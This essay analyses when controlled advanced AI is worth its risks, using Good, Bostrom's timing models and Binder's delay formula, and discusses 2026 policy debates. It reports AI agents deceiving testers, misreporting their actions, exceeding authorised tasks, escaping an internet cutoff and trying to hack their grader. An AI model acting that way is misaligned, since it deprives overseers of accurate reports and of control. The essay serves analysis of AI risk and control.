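# When controlled advanced AI would bring large benefits, and what control is worth

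## What is being weighed, and the terms used

The idea that advanced AI could bring enormous benefits if people can control it dates from the early decades of computing. Its best-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

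Good's paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good thought that war, pollution and the nuclear arms race had become too difficult for people to solve by unaided thinking. Barrat also notes that writers who quote Good's line about the last invention almost always cut the proviso about control, which makes a conditional claim look unconditional. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, kept the condition. They wrote that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

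Good's proviso is odd because people would ask the machine itself how to control it, and its advice is worth having only if it is already honest and cooperative. Some control therefore has to come first. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge objected more bluntly in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

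Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is close to what people now call superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Transformative AI is a less demanding term for AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could do that and still be worse than people at many things.

### Three meanings of "controlled"

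At different points in his life Good worried about three different things, and all three go by the name of control.

The docility Good wrote about in 1965 is mostly a matter of controllability, the degree to which people can direct, correct and stop a system, whatever its capability. In 1959 he had emphasized alignment, the match between what a system aims at and what its developers or users intend. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that machines that design better machines might lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". In a short autobiographical note from 1998, which Barrat later read among Good's papers, he suspected that "survival" in the famous opening sentence of his 1965 paper should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would leave people unable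 to prevent the machines from taking over. This is a worry about governance, which concerns whether society can hold to account the companies and states that build and run AI.

Any one of them can fail while the others hold. A washing machine that locks its door until the cycle ends does what its owner wants, and consumer law covers its maker, but it lacks controllability, because an owner who spots a passport in the drum can only watch. A satnav set to find the fastest route sends a driver with a carsick child over a mountain pass. The driver can overrule it or switch it off at any moment, but its goal doesn't match the easy journey the driver wanted. A landlord's camera in a shared hallway may record exactly what the landlord wants and stop the instant he presses a button, but the tenants have nobody to complain to, and no improvement to the camera will help them.

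Improving one of the three can weaken another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) illustrates this with computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's ranking of types of control by how much the system decides for itself. A system that follows orders to the letter will also follow harmful or badly worded ones. Developers can reduce that danger by giving it more freedom to interpret requests, but people then have less direct say over what it does. Weak governance can damage the other two. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes a race in which developers, each trying to be first, spend less on safety research and refuse the delays that testing requires.

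Most research defines loss of control but not control itself, a gap that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) tries to fill. Definitions of loss of control also vary in how much they cover. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology's broader definition, given in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), covers any system that has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return it to an earlier safe state. A brief failure at one company could meet the institute's definition but fall far short of the international report's. Two experts who give very different odds of "loss of control" may therefore differ only in the definition they use.

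People can lose control of an AI system even if it does not resist them. The international reports distinguish active loss, in which AI systems work around or against human oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand over important decisions because their competitors do or because they have come to trust the system. A firm that has dismissed everyone able to do the work by hand can still switch its system off, but doing so would close the firm. People may also give up control on purpose by releasing a highly autonomous system, a possibility included in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

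### What counts as a benefit, and what as a catastrophe

Longer life is the most important benefit in much of the argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom, a philosopher, expects superintelligence to speed up medicine enough to cure diseases and reverse ageing. The next benefit is wealth. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn think machines that can do almost all human work, including research, could raise economic growth by several orders of magnitude. Knowledge is also a benefit, partly because it helps people live longer and become wealthier, and partly because people value understanding the world and themselves for its own sake. The last benefit is protection from other dangers. An aligned superintelligence might help governments avoid wars or counter new bioweapons, which matters to the comparison because the world is also dangerous without superintelligence.

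These benefits can also cause problems. Good predicted in 1962 that the machines would have to offer political and economic advice to make up for problems they had caused, including overpopulation after disease was eliminated and unemployment after cheap robots arrived.

The benefits are weighed against the risk of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) uses slightly different wording, referring to the end of "Earth-originating intelligent life". The difference matters if machines outlive people, since intelligent life from Earth would then arguably survive. Humanity could also permanently lose most of its potential without anyone dying early, for example under a worldwide tyranny that no one could ever remove. A perfectly obedient AI might keep such a tyranny in power. Smaller disasters,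 from which the world recovers, matter too, but most of the models leave them out and treat a launch as either a success or an existential catastrophe.

### Tools for comparing them

The basic tool is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that without superintelligence a person can expect 40 more years of life, and that launching it would either kill everyone at once or give each person 200 years on average. At a launch risk of 10%, launching has an expected value of 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 0 = 180 years, compared with 40 for not launching. The break-even risk, at which the two options have equal expected value, is 1 − 40/200, or 80%. Anyone who finds that figure absurd has reason to examine the assumptions behind it, and the other tools are ways of doing so.

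Diminishing marginal utility is the assumption that each further gain in wealth or lifespan is worth less than the one before. This is hardly controversial for money. Bostrom remarked in 2003 that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of far more modest means. He thought the assumption was much less clear for years of healthy life. This matters because if the value of a life grows only with the square root of its length, 200 years are worth a little over twice as much as 40, rather than five times as much.

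A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a model reduces the weight of future benefits. At 3% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today. One usual reason for discounting is that people may not live to enjoy later benefits. Bostrom's 2026 model accounts for deaths separately, so its discount rate reflects only pure time preference, which means caring less about something because it is further off. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, commonly reject pure time preference for moral questions because a year of someone's life does not seem to be worth less because of when it occurs.

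These assumptions greatly change the answer for the same gamble. In the discounted row, a 40-year life expectancy corresponds to a constant 2.5% yearly chance of death, and a 200-year expectancy to 0.5%. The value of a life is then 1 divided by the sum of that chance and the discount rate.

| Assumption | Value without launch | Value of a successful launch | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 40 | 200 | 80% |
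| Value grows with the square root of lifespan | 6.3 | 14.1 | 55% |
| 3% yearly discount rate | 18.2 | 28.6 | 36% |

So far the choice has been now or never, but when the choice is about timing, two kinds of danger need separate names. Background hazard is the yearly chance of death, or of catastrophe, that continues while AI is delayed. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is less than 1% of the world's roughly eight billion people, well below the 2.5% in the example, because much of the population is young and the chance of death climbs steeply with age. The example's constant rate keeps the algebra simple, but it overstates how many deaths a short delay would cause.

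Launch risk is the one-off chance that deploying superintelligence ends in catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord calls it transition risk, and Bostrom once called it step risk, according to a footnote in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Delay is worth considering because further safety work may reduce launch risk. The rate of safety progress is the fraction by which a year of that work reduces it. If launch risk starts at 20% and the rate is 10% a year, the risk falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. During the delay, everyone still faces the background hazard.

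Economists usually use the value of a statistical life to work out how much to spend on safety. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would save one of them on average, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. Governments use such figures to decide whether a crash barrier or a clean-air rule is worth its cost. The method is meant for small risks, since hardly anyone would accept certain death for $10 million. To apply the figure to a large chance of extinction, economists need further assumptions about how the price rises with the risk.

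All of these sums leave open whose lives to count. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that any large choice changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, so almost no particular person of the far future belongs to the second group. In practice, the view therefore counts only people alive today. The impersonal view also counts the lives of people who will exist only if we make a particular choice, and there could be vastly more of them.

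On the impersonal view, a 50-year delay that halves launch risk is almost pure gain, because 50 years is negligible in a future that might last millions. On the person-affecting view, the delay does great harm, because at a yearly hazard of 2.5%, fewer than three in ten of the people alive at the start would still be alive at the end. The views also differ over risks that everyone shares. For each person now alive, a 10% launch risk is the same gamble as taking a medicine that kills one patient in ten. But the medicine's survivors can still have children, while a failed launch leaves nobody, and on the impersonal view the loss of future generations is by far the greater part of the harm. Many people give some weight to both views, and as Bostrom conceded, such mixed positions may favor either conclusion.

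### Why the question is now practical

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, and Anthropic and Google released new flagship models within the same ten days, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, says that GPT-6.2 surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Outside testers describe its abilities as more uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, but judged it bad at software engineering. In *Astra 6.2's Brain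 Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) finds that it solves extremely hard problems but often cannot work out what the user wanted, which is an alignment fault in a very capable system. None of this amounts to superintelligence, but one of the eleven fields in the GDPx benchmark is recursive self-improvement, the step on which Good's argument rests. After a year of incidents with AI agents and pauses in training, developers and governments have to decide how fast to go and on what conditions.

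Some hold that the benefits of controlled advanced AI are so large and lasting that people should secure control first and accept the delay. The most pessimistic of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, want a global ban on advanced AI. Others argue that superintelligence should come soon, even at considerable risk, because it might prevent tens of millions of deaths for each year it arrives earlier. A third group doubts that people must choose between control and speed, because more limited systems could deliver most of the benefits without superintelligence. Still others think the debate focuses too much on the AI itself, since how much good a perfectly obedient AI does depends on the people it obeys.

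## The view that large benefits are a reason to secure control first

People who want control first often expect as much benefit from advanced AI as people who want it soon. They usually reason from the impersonal view, on which even a long delay is short compared with the future that a catastrophe would destroy. The best-known version of this argument is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, although the first half of that paper reads like an argument for hurrying.

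### What a second of delay costs

Most of the energy that stars give off goes to waste. An advanced civilization could use it to support people, so for each year that humanity delays spreading into space, people who could have lived never will. To estimate how many, Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. He uses other people's estimates that computers built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. One star could then run 10²⁵ simulated human minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives.

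A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second. Bostrom gives 10²⁹, and at one point "more than" 10²⁹, which is about three times too high on his own inputs. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person, he repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star. That gives 10²³ people and a loss of about 3 × 10¹³ lives a second, so his "over ten trillion" is correct.

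On these numbers, few charities could do as much good as bringing space settlement forward by a single second. Bostrom still tells utilitarians to put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total. Adding one percentage point of existential risk loses a hundredth in expectation, as much as a ten-million-year delay. Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years" follows from assuming a future somewhat longer than a billion years. He used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost through delay, though later writers often use it to mean the value lost through extinction.

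His threefold error does not affect the comparison, because the number of lives cancels out. If each star could support twice as many people, a year's delay and extinction would each lose twice as many lives. The comparison depends on how long the benefits last. Their size matters more when control requires money, since the cost of a safety team or another round of tests does not rise with the value of what it protects. Larger potential benefits from AI therefore justify a larger budget for control, but it does not follow that people should wait longer.

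### How long to wait

Nobody proposes a delay of ten million years, and one good reason is that something else would probably destroy humanity first. Damon Binder built a model in 2021 that takes this into account. Let p(t) be the launch risk after t years of safety work, and let h be the yearly background hazard, here only from existential dangers such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The chance of surviving until year t is e^(−ht), and the chance that the launch then goes well is 1 − p(t). The best launch date is the one that maximizes

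(1 − p(t)) × e^(−ht).

Binder treats a launch as ending in either complete success or extinction, and ignores what happens before the launch, reasoning that the future after it is far more valuable.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as one more year would raise the chance of a safe launch by a larger fraction than h. If launch risk falls at a steady proportional rate k, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to h/(h + k).

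According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead at full speed. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, so that k is about 0.105, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the formula gives a launch risk of about 0.9%. Safety work reaches that level after about 38 years.

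| Years of delay | Launch risk | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 99.0% | 81.7% |
| 20 | 6.1% | 98.0% | 92.1% |
| 38 | 0.9% | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Most of the gain from waiting comes early. The first ten years of delay raise the chance of a good outcome by almost 32 percentage points, while the last 18 years before the optimum raise it by about three. If governments could delay a launch for 20 years but not for 38, they would still get most of the gain.

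A lower starting risk shortens the best wait without changing the launch risk worth taking. Starting from 20%, the best launch comes after 29 years, again at a risk of about 0.9%. The rate of safety progress affects both the wait and the launch risk. At 2% a year instead of 10%, the best wait is about 117 years, the launch risk is 4.7%, and the overall chance of a good outcome is only 85%. If waiting brought no safety progress, the best time to launch would be now, because delay would only prolong exposure to the other dangers. The strength of the case for delay therefore depends on the evidence that safety improves with time.

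Binder also noticed that a government which cares mainly about its own survival would launch too early. If it faces a 0.5% yearly chance of destruction, five times humanity's, it does best to launch after 23 years, at a risk of 4.5%. He concluded that publishing a safety technique could make the world more dangerous, if the technique lowered the risk to a level that such a government would accept but humanity should not. But this can only happen if something, such as a treaty, would otherwise have stopped the government from launching later. If the risk was going to fall to 4.5% anyway, a technique that lowers it to 4% at once makes the launch safer.

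### Putting protection first

Waiting helps only if people use the time on the right work. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed a principle for choosing that work. The principle, differential technological development, is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. This requires less of governments than a permanent ban does. If many countries could eventually build a technology, nobody may be able to prevent it permanently, but people may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. For example, Bostrom wanted defenses against nanotechnology weapons in place before many states could build such weapons.

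Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the principle in a 2022 paper, *Differential Technology Development*. They pointed out that one technology can reduce the risk from another by making it safer, by defending society against it, or by replacing it and bringing similar benefits at less risk. In AI, a tool that lets researchers see what a system is planning would make that system safer. Software that finds and repairs security holes before attackers use them would defend society. A program that can only design drugs might replace a more general system.

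In Binder's formula, better defenses against pandemics lower the background hazard, which makes waiting less risky. Halving the hazard in the example lengthens the best wait by between six and seven years and raises the chance of a good outcome. Faster safety research shortens the best wait. If launch risk fell by 20% a year instead of 10%, the best launch would come after 21 years instead of 38, and the overall chance of success would rise to 97%. Anyone impatient for the benefits therefore has a strong reason to pay for research on control.

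It is hard to tell protective work from dangerous work in advance. A program that finds security holes is just as useful to attackers as to defenders, and whether it protects anybody depends on whether defenders get it first and how quickly they fix the holes it finds.

### Control as part of usefulness

Control takes time and money, but it is also part of what makes an AI system worth having. OpenAI found this with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it designed to carry out complicated tasks with little human help. The company had planned to release the system in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026, but shelved it on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the system was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that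 users had authorized without checking back. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, mentioned these evaluations, but the press did not name them.

The system had also become less prone to "model laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Customers want persistence from an agent that works alone, but a persistent agent is also more likely to push past a limit. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes OpenAI as having to choose between more persistence and less unauthorized behavior.

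An agent's commercial value depends partly on whether its reports are reliable. Suppose an agent does ten jobs that would each take a person an hour. If its reports are reliable, the user spends five minutes checking each job and saves more than nine hours. If the agent sometimes conceals what it did, the user may need 40 minutes to check each job, and the saving drops to three hours and 20 minutes. Making the agent faster would not shorten those checks. The more work people want to hand over, the more of its value depends on whether they can trust the agent's reports.

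This gives companies a selfish reason to invest in control, and in OpenAI's case the delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the decision. But customers only push for the kinds of control they notice are missing. An agent that misbehaved only when it had a real chance of seizing power would sell very well until then. Withholding a system from release also doesn't determine what it can do inside the company. In an incident on 20 September that involved no customers, another of OpenAI's systems, still in training and supposedly cut off from the internet, got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

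If control makes AI more useful, research on control may also speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research. It helped turn chatbots into products that millions of people pay for, and the revenue funded more powerful systems. An agent that reliably stays within its instructions would have the same effect, because firms would give it more work.

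Whether such research is worth doing depends on how far it brings the launch forward. If safety progress cuts launch risk by 10% a year, halving the risk takes about six and a half years. A technique that immediately halves the risk is therefore still worthwhile if it brings the launch forward by three years, but if it brings the launch forward by ten, people will face a higher risk than if nobody had invented it. This counts against some safety work, though hardly against work such as securing a company's computers against theft, which adds little to what its systems can do.

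### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now wants the industry to accept some delay in return for control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he thinks companies must now improve their systems more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

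Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first is that AI, he writes, has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are increasingly able to help build their successors. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

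He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have done much with the time. Systems then were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or to act coherently in the world, and he compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's systems misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, researchers could greatly reduce the risk.

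His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains its systems as well as how the finished systems behave. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the details include desks, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
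2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid some such agreements, so he wants an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. These would start with something narrow, such as a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons, and could in principle go as far as a full pause.

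The heads of several rival companies soon endorsed the plan. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that strict rules would burden newcomers and protect established companies such as Anthropic. If so, one drawback of control would be weaker competition, from which some of the companies recommending control would profit.

Amodei's "year or two" is far shorter than the 38 years in the example, which shows how much he expects from safety research. If the risk fell by 10% a year, two years would bring a launch risk of 50% down to about 40%, which few people would call a great reduction. Halving it in two years would take a rate of about 29%. That is possible if researchers can learn as much from today's systems as he thinks, but he mostly asserts this rather than showing it.

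In his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build the technology, and that the right choices could make that risk very small. This is a fair criticism of any model in which risk falls simply because years go by. He still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Anthropic hopes to set an example that others follow, which it can do best from the lead, but he concedes that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

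The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff. He agrees that careless developers make things worse and that safeguards solve most problems with present systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, encouraging competitors both to match those standards and to race does more harm than good.

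Others would put off the decision to slow down. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warn that slower progress could delay new cures and abundant robotic labor. They want the United States to prepare now in case it has to slow AI research, through measures that would have little downside if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. This is the least demanding way to put control first, because it makes a slowdown possible without starting one. It works only if governments recognize the danger while they can still act on it.

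### How much depends on the far future

Bostrom holds that even the slightest effect on the chance that humanity eventually settles space outweighs any effect on when it does. Taken literally, this has strange implications. With 10³⁸ lives at stake in every century, a project with one chance in 10²⁰ of preventing extinction would save 10¹⁸ expected lives a century, and would be a better use of money than certainly saving all eight billion people alive today. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many take it as a sign of a mistake, either in multiplying tiny probabilities by vast values or in the values themselves. In practice, nobody could tell whether such a project was slightly more likely to prevent extinction or to cause it.

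The figure of ten million years is also sensitive to assumptions about later risks and discounting. Suppose superintelligence arrives safely, but other dangers still pose a 0.1% chance of extinction every year. Humanity could then expect to survive about another 1,000 years, and a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify only ten years of delay. With a discount rate of 3%, it would justify about four months, even if the benefits lasted forever. Bostrom allows for some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny to preserve his figure.

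The case for a delay of decades is much more robust than that figure. If the other dangers continue after a successful launch, the future is worth less, but by the same factor whatever the launch date, so the best wait in Binder's example remains 38 years. But discounting, modelled as an extra 3% a year of background hazard, cuts the best wait to seven and a half years and raises the acceptable launch risk to 23%. Even then, someone who started with a 50% launch risk would not launch at once.

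At first, the case for waiting also doesn't depend on future generations. In the first year of the example, launch risk falls from 50% to 45%, which means 400 million fewer expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of that year's 62 million or so deaths, the delay would prevent more deaths than it allowed. This remains true of each further year of delay until launch risk has fallen to just under 8%, after about 18 years. From then on, the case for further delay depends mainly on people who do not yet exist.

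More than a billion people would die during those 18 years, and more still as the population aged. An 80-year-old has little to gain from a launch that far away, however safe it is. Counting deaths alone also leaves out how much life each person loses. Bostrom reasoned in 2003 that if nobody now alive will live much beyond a normal lifespan, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each person, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. If advanced technology could extend life enormously, living people would lose far more in a catastrophe, but also far more by dying before the technology arrived. He concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance safety against speed, and in his 2026 paper he finds that even a high risk is often worth accepting.

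## The view that delay costs lives and superintelligence should come soon

Advocates of speed have to address the possibility that superintelligence kills everyone. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed it in 2023, calling the idea that AI would decide to kill people a category error because software is not alive. He wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that holding back an AI that could have saved people was a form of murder. But slowing down saves lives on balance if the faster course would have killed more people, so the charge of murder holds only if the danger is imaginary. That has become harder to believe since July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face even though they were not alive and nobody had told them to do it.

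Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company founded to automate work, makes a more careful case. He gives great weight to people now alive, many of whom would die during a long delay. He also doubts that the impersonal view favors caution as strongly as most people think, because AI systems that replaced humanity might have valuable lives. This second argument requires that the systems be conscious and that their lives go well, and nobody yet knows how to check either.

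Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes the most detailed argument for developing superintelligence soon, while accepting that doing so is dangerous. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view to work out its implications and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient will probably survive any given day, but the small daily risks add up, and the patient can expect to live only several more months. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk but, if it succeeds, brings many more years in better health. Several critics of AI development have instead compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong comparison because someone who refuses to play roulette goes home healthy.

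Humanity's disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality, which kills 170,000 people a day. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

He is right that refusing to launch is not a safe option for anyone now alive. But the patient in his analogy has months to live, while the average living person has about 40 years. Someone with 40 years left might sensibly delay the operation for a long time if the surgeon's rate of fatal mistakes fell by a tenth each year.

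### What the 97% threshold means

In the simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without it people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the launch risk, launching raises life expectancy when

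(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the threshold would be 98.6%.

The threshold leaves out the option of waiting, so it doesn't mean that anyone should launch at a risk of 97%, or even 50%. A family facing homelessness might be right to pay a million dollars for a house, but not if they have somewhere to stay while the price falls by a tenth every year.

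The result also depends heavily on how people value very long lives. At a risk of 97%, life expectancy is 42 years, but that average combines a 97% chance of immediate death with a 3% chance of living for many centuries. With a 3% discount rate, a successful launch is worth about 33 discounted years and no launch is worth about 18, so the threshold drops to 44%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33% even without discounting. In the version of the paper on his website, Bostrom calls it "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the version he posted for online discussion, he more accurately calls this only "plausible".

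The 97% is the chance of extinction, and misalignment might not kill everyone. Bostrom therefore thinks that, on his assumptions, people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment, plausibly 100%. Footnote 21 defines launch risk more generally as the fraction of humanity expected to die.

One critic in the online discussion thought that this footnote undermined much of the argument. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each, the average would again be 42 years, so the model would favor the launch. For a selfish person who has no idea which group she will be in, this is the same gamble as a 3% chance that everybody lives. But if the survivors would be the people who own the machines, everyone else would have an excellent reason to refuse. Another commenter asked why the long lives should go to everybody. Bostrom puts most questions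 about who benefits outside the paper's scope, so the threshold applies only where people face roughly equal odds.

There may also be outcomes worse than death. Several commenters worried that a partly successful attempt at alignment could leave most people in permanent servitude. The model measures only years of life, so such a future would count as a success.

### How long to wait

The timing model adds safety progress. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before the launch, here 1/40 or 0.025, and let m₁ be the chance after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.000714. Launch risk starts at p₀ and falls continuously at a rate r, so that after t years it is p = p₀e^(−rt). If the launch comes after t years, a person's expected remaining life is

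E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p)/m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years of life that follow if it does.

To find the best date, compare the gain and the loss from waiting slightly longer. Per year of delay, a person gains a year of ordinary life and a cut of rp in launch risk, and each unit of risk is worth 1/m₁ years. Against this, she has a chance m₀ of dying before a launch that would have given her (1 − p)/m₁ years on average. Gain and loss are equal when

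1 + rp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁,

and solving for p gives

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Below this level of risk, further waiting costs more life than it saves. The starting risk p₀ does not appear in the expression, so a more dangerous start means a longer wait but the same risk at the end of it. The time that the risk takes to fall from p₀ to this level is the best delay:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

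If the risk is below that level from the start, the best time to launch is immediately.

If safety work cuts launch risk by 10% a year, r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the risk at a delayed launch is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%. The risk takes about eight months to fall that far from 20%, and about 9.4 years from 50%. In the 50% case, a fifth of the people in the model die waiting, but the delay raises each person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 50% to 64%, and life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

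The table shows the best delay for different starting risks and rates of progress.

| Yearly safety progress | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk | Risk at a delayed launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 69% |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3% |
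| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk and 1% progress, the same as for an 80% risk. This looks like a misprint, since his formula gives 31.4 years.

On this view, a long delay makes sense when the danger is high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough to finish the work. If it is very slow, there is often no reason to wait at all, because people would die before it helped them much. For example, a 50% chance of killing everyone would be worth taking today if the risk were falling by only 1% a year.

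For a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, Binder's formula gives a delay of 38 years, while Bostrom's nearly identical one gives 9.4. Most of the difference comes from the background hazard. Binder uses 0.1% a year, the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, while Bostrom uses 2.5%, the chance that a given person dies from any cause.

Even on the person-affecting view, an annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for a short delay, since the real rate is slightly under 0.8%. With the real rate in the formula, the acceptable launch risk falls from 19% to about 6%. The best delay grows from eight months to 11 years if the risk starts at 20%, and from 9.4 years to about 20 if it starts at 50%. These delays are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, the conclusion that a 20% starting risk justifies a delay of only months depends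 on the 2.5% rate.

### What shifts the answer

Bostrom goes on to change the assumptions one at a time. With safety progress of 10% a year, the best delays are:

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
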